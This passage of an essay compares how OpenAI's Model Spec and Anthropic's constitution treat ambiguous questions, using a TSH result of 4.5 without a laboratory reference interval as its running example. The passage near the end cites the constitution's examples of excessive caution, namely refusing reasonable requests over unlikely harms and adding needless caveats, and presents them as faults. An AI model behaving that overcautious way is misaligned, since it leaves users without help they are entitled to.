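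Because the conditional answer doesn't depend on *w*, it is correct whatever limit the laboratory prints. It therefore counts as a hedged right answer, which ranks above no answer. Only a confident right answer ranks higher, and the model can't be sure of giving one until it has the interval. Adding "probably" to a guess helps much less, because the guess can still be wrong. For a user with Roche's interval, "4.5 is probably normal" is a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below a refusal.

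OpenAI also advised models to hedge with ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. For uncertain numbers, it recommended round figures or ranges, such as "100–150" extinct species of large animals instead of "127". Rounding works less well for laboratory limits. A model that rounded the upper limit for TSH to "about 4" or "4 to 5" would hide the difference between 4.2 and 4.94, which decides the answer.

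### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI changed its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. In August, according to the release notes, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. On 29 October, it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also adjusted some defaults and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

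OpenAI seems to have kept its general approach to unclear requests when it updated its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. By his summary, a model should cover every possible meaning of an ambiguous question if it can and seek clarification as needed. For the TSH question, which has only two possible verdicts, that favours a conditional answer. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

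A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with context, including what a model remembers from earlier conversations. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, a model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, rather than decide silently. This is in effect a rule against frame collapse. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

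KIberblick adds that a model should weigh the usefulness of a remembered fact against the risk that it is out of date. Suppose a user mentioned being pregnant some months ago and now asks about a TSH of 4.5. Pregnancy could change the answer, but the user may no longer be pregnant. Asking neutrally whether the user is pregnant now would be safer than ignoring the memory or relying on it.

### Anthropic's constitution

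Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution accordingly gives less guidance on particular requests and leaves more to the model's judgement.

Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request by considering the goal behind it as well as its wording, without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants. If the request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask. Someone who asks whether 4.5 is normal probably also wants to know whether to worry, so under this guidance a good reply would also mention the usual treatment threshold and the exception for pregnancy.

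The constitution treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, even when Anthropic thinks it is justified. Its examples of excessive caution include refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and adding unnecessary caveats. Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation and to be honest about how certain it is. That rules out calling a test result "normal" without qualification when the answer depends on the laboratory.

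Anthropic wants Claude to tell users when it won't help with something, so that they can look for help elsewhere. How much this reduces the harm of a refusal depends on what they find.

### What the two documents leave open

Neither document gives a specific rule for blood results without a reference interval. For the TSH question, both count against answering "slightly high" without explanation and against simply refusing. Stating an assumption, giving a conditional answer and asking for the printed interval all seem acceptable under both.

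OpenAI's examples support different choices among the three. The model should assume a common limit and invite a correction if the TSH question is like the one about Rochester, but ask or cover each case if it is like the one about the Giants. The choice depends on how dominant one limit is where the user lives and how bad a mistake would be, and neither company sets a threshold for these.

The Rochester approach also relies on the user to spot a wrong assumption, which is much easier with a list of colleges than with a TSH limit. OpenAI recommends assumptions "that the user can correct", and users can correct an assumed TSH limit only if they learn from the reply where to find the real one.

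Whether to include a caveat is also a matter of judgement. A sentence about pregnancy is irrelevant to most people with a TSH of 4.5 but very important to a few. Anthropic's warning against needless caveats doesn't settle whether to include that sentence, because the conversation usually doesn't show whether the user is one of those few.

Developers can also take much of the decision away from the model by forbidding clarifying questions, requiring them or supplying the laboratory's interval themselves.
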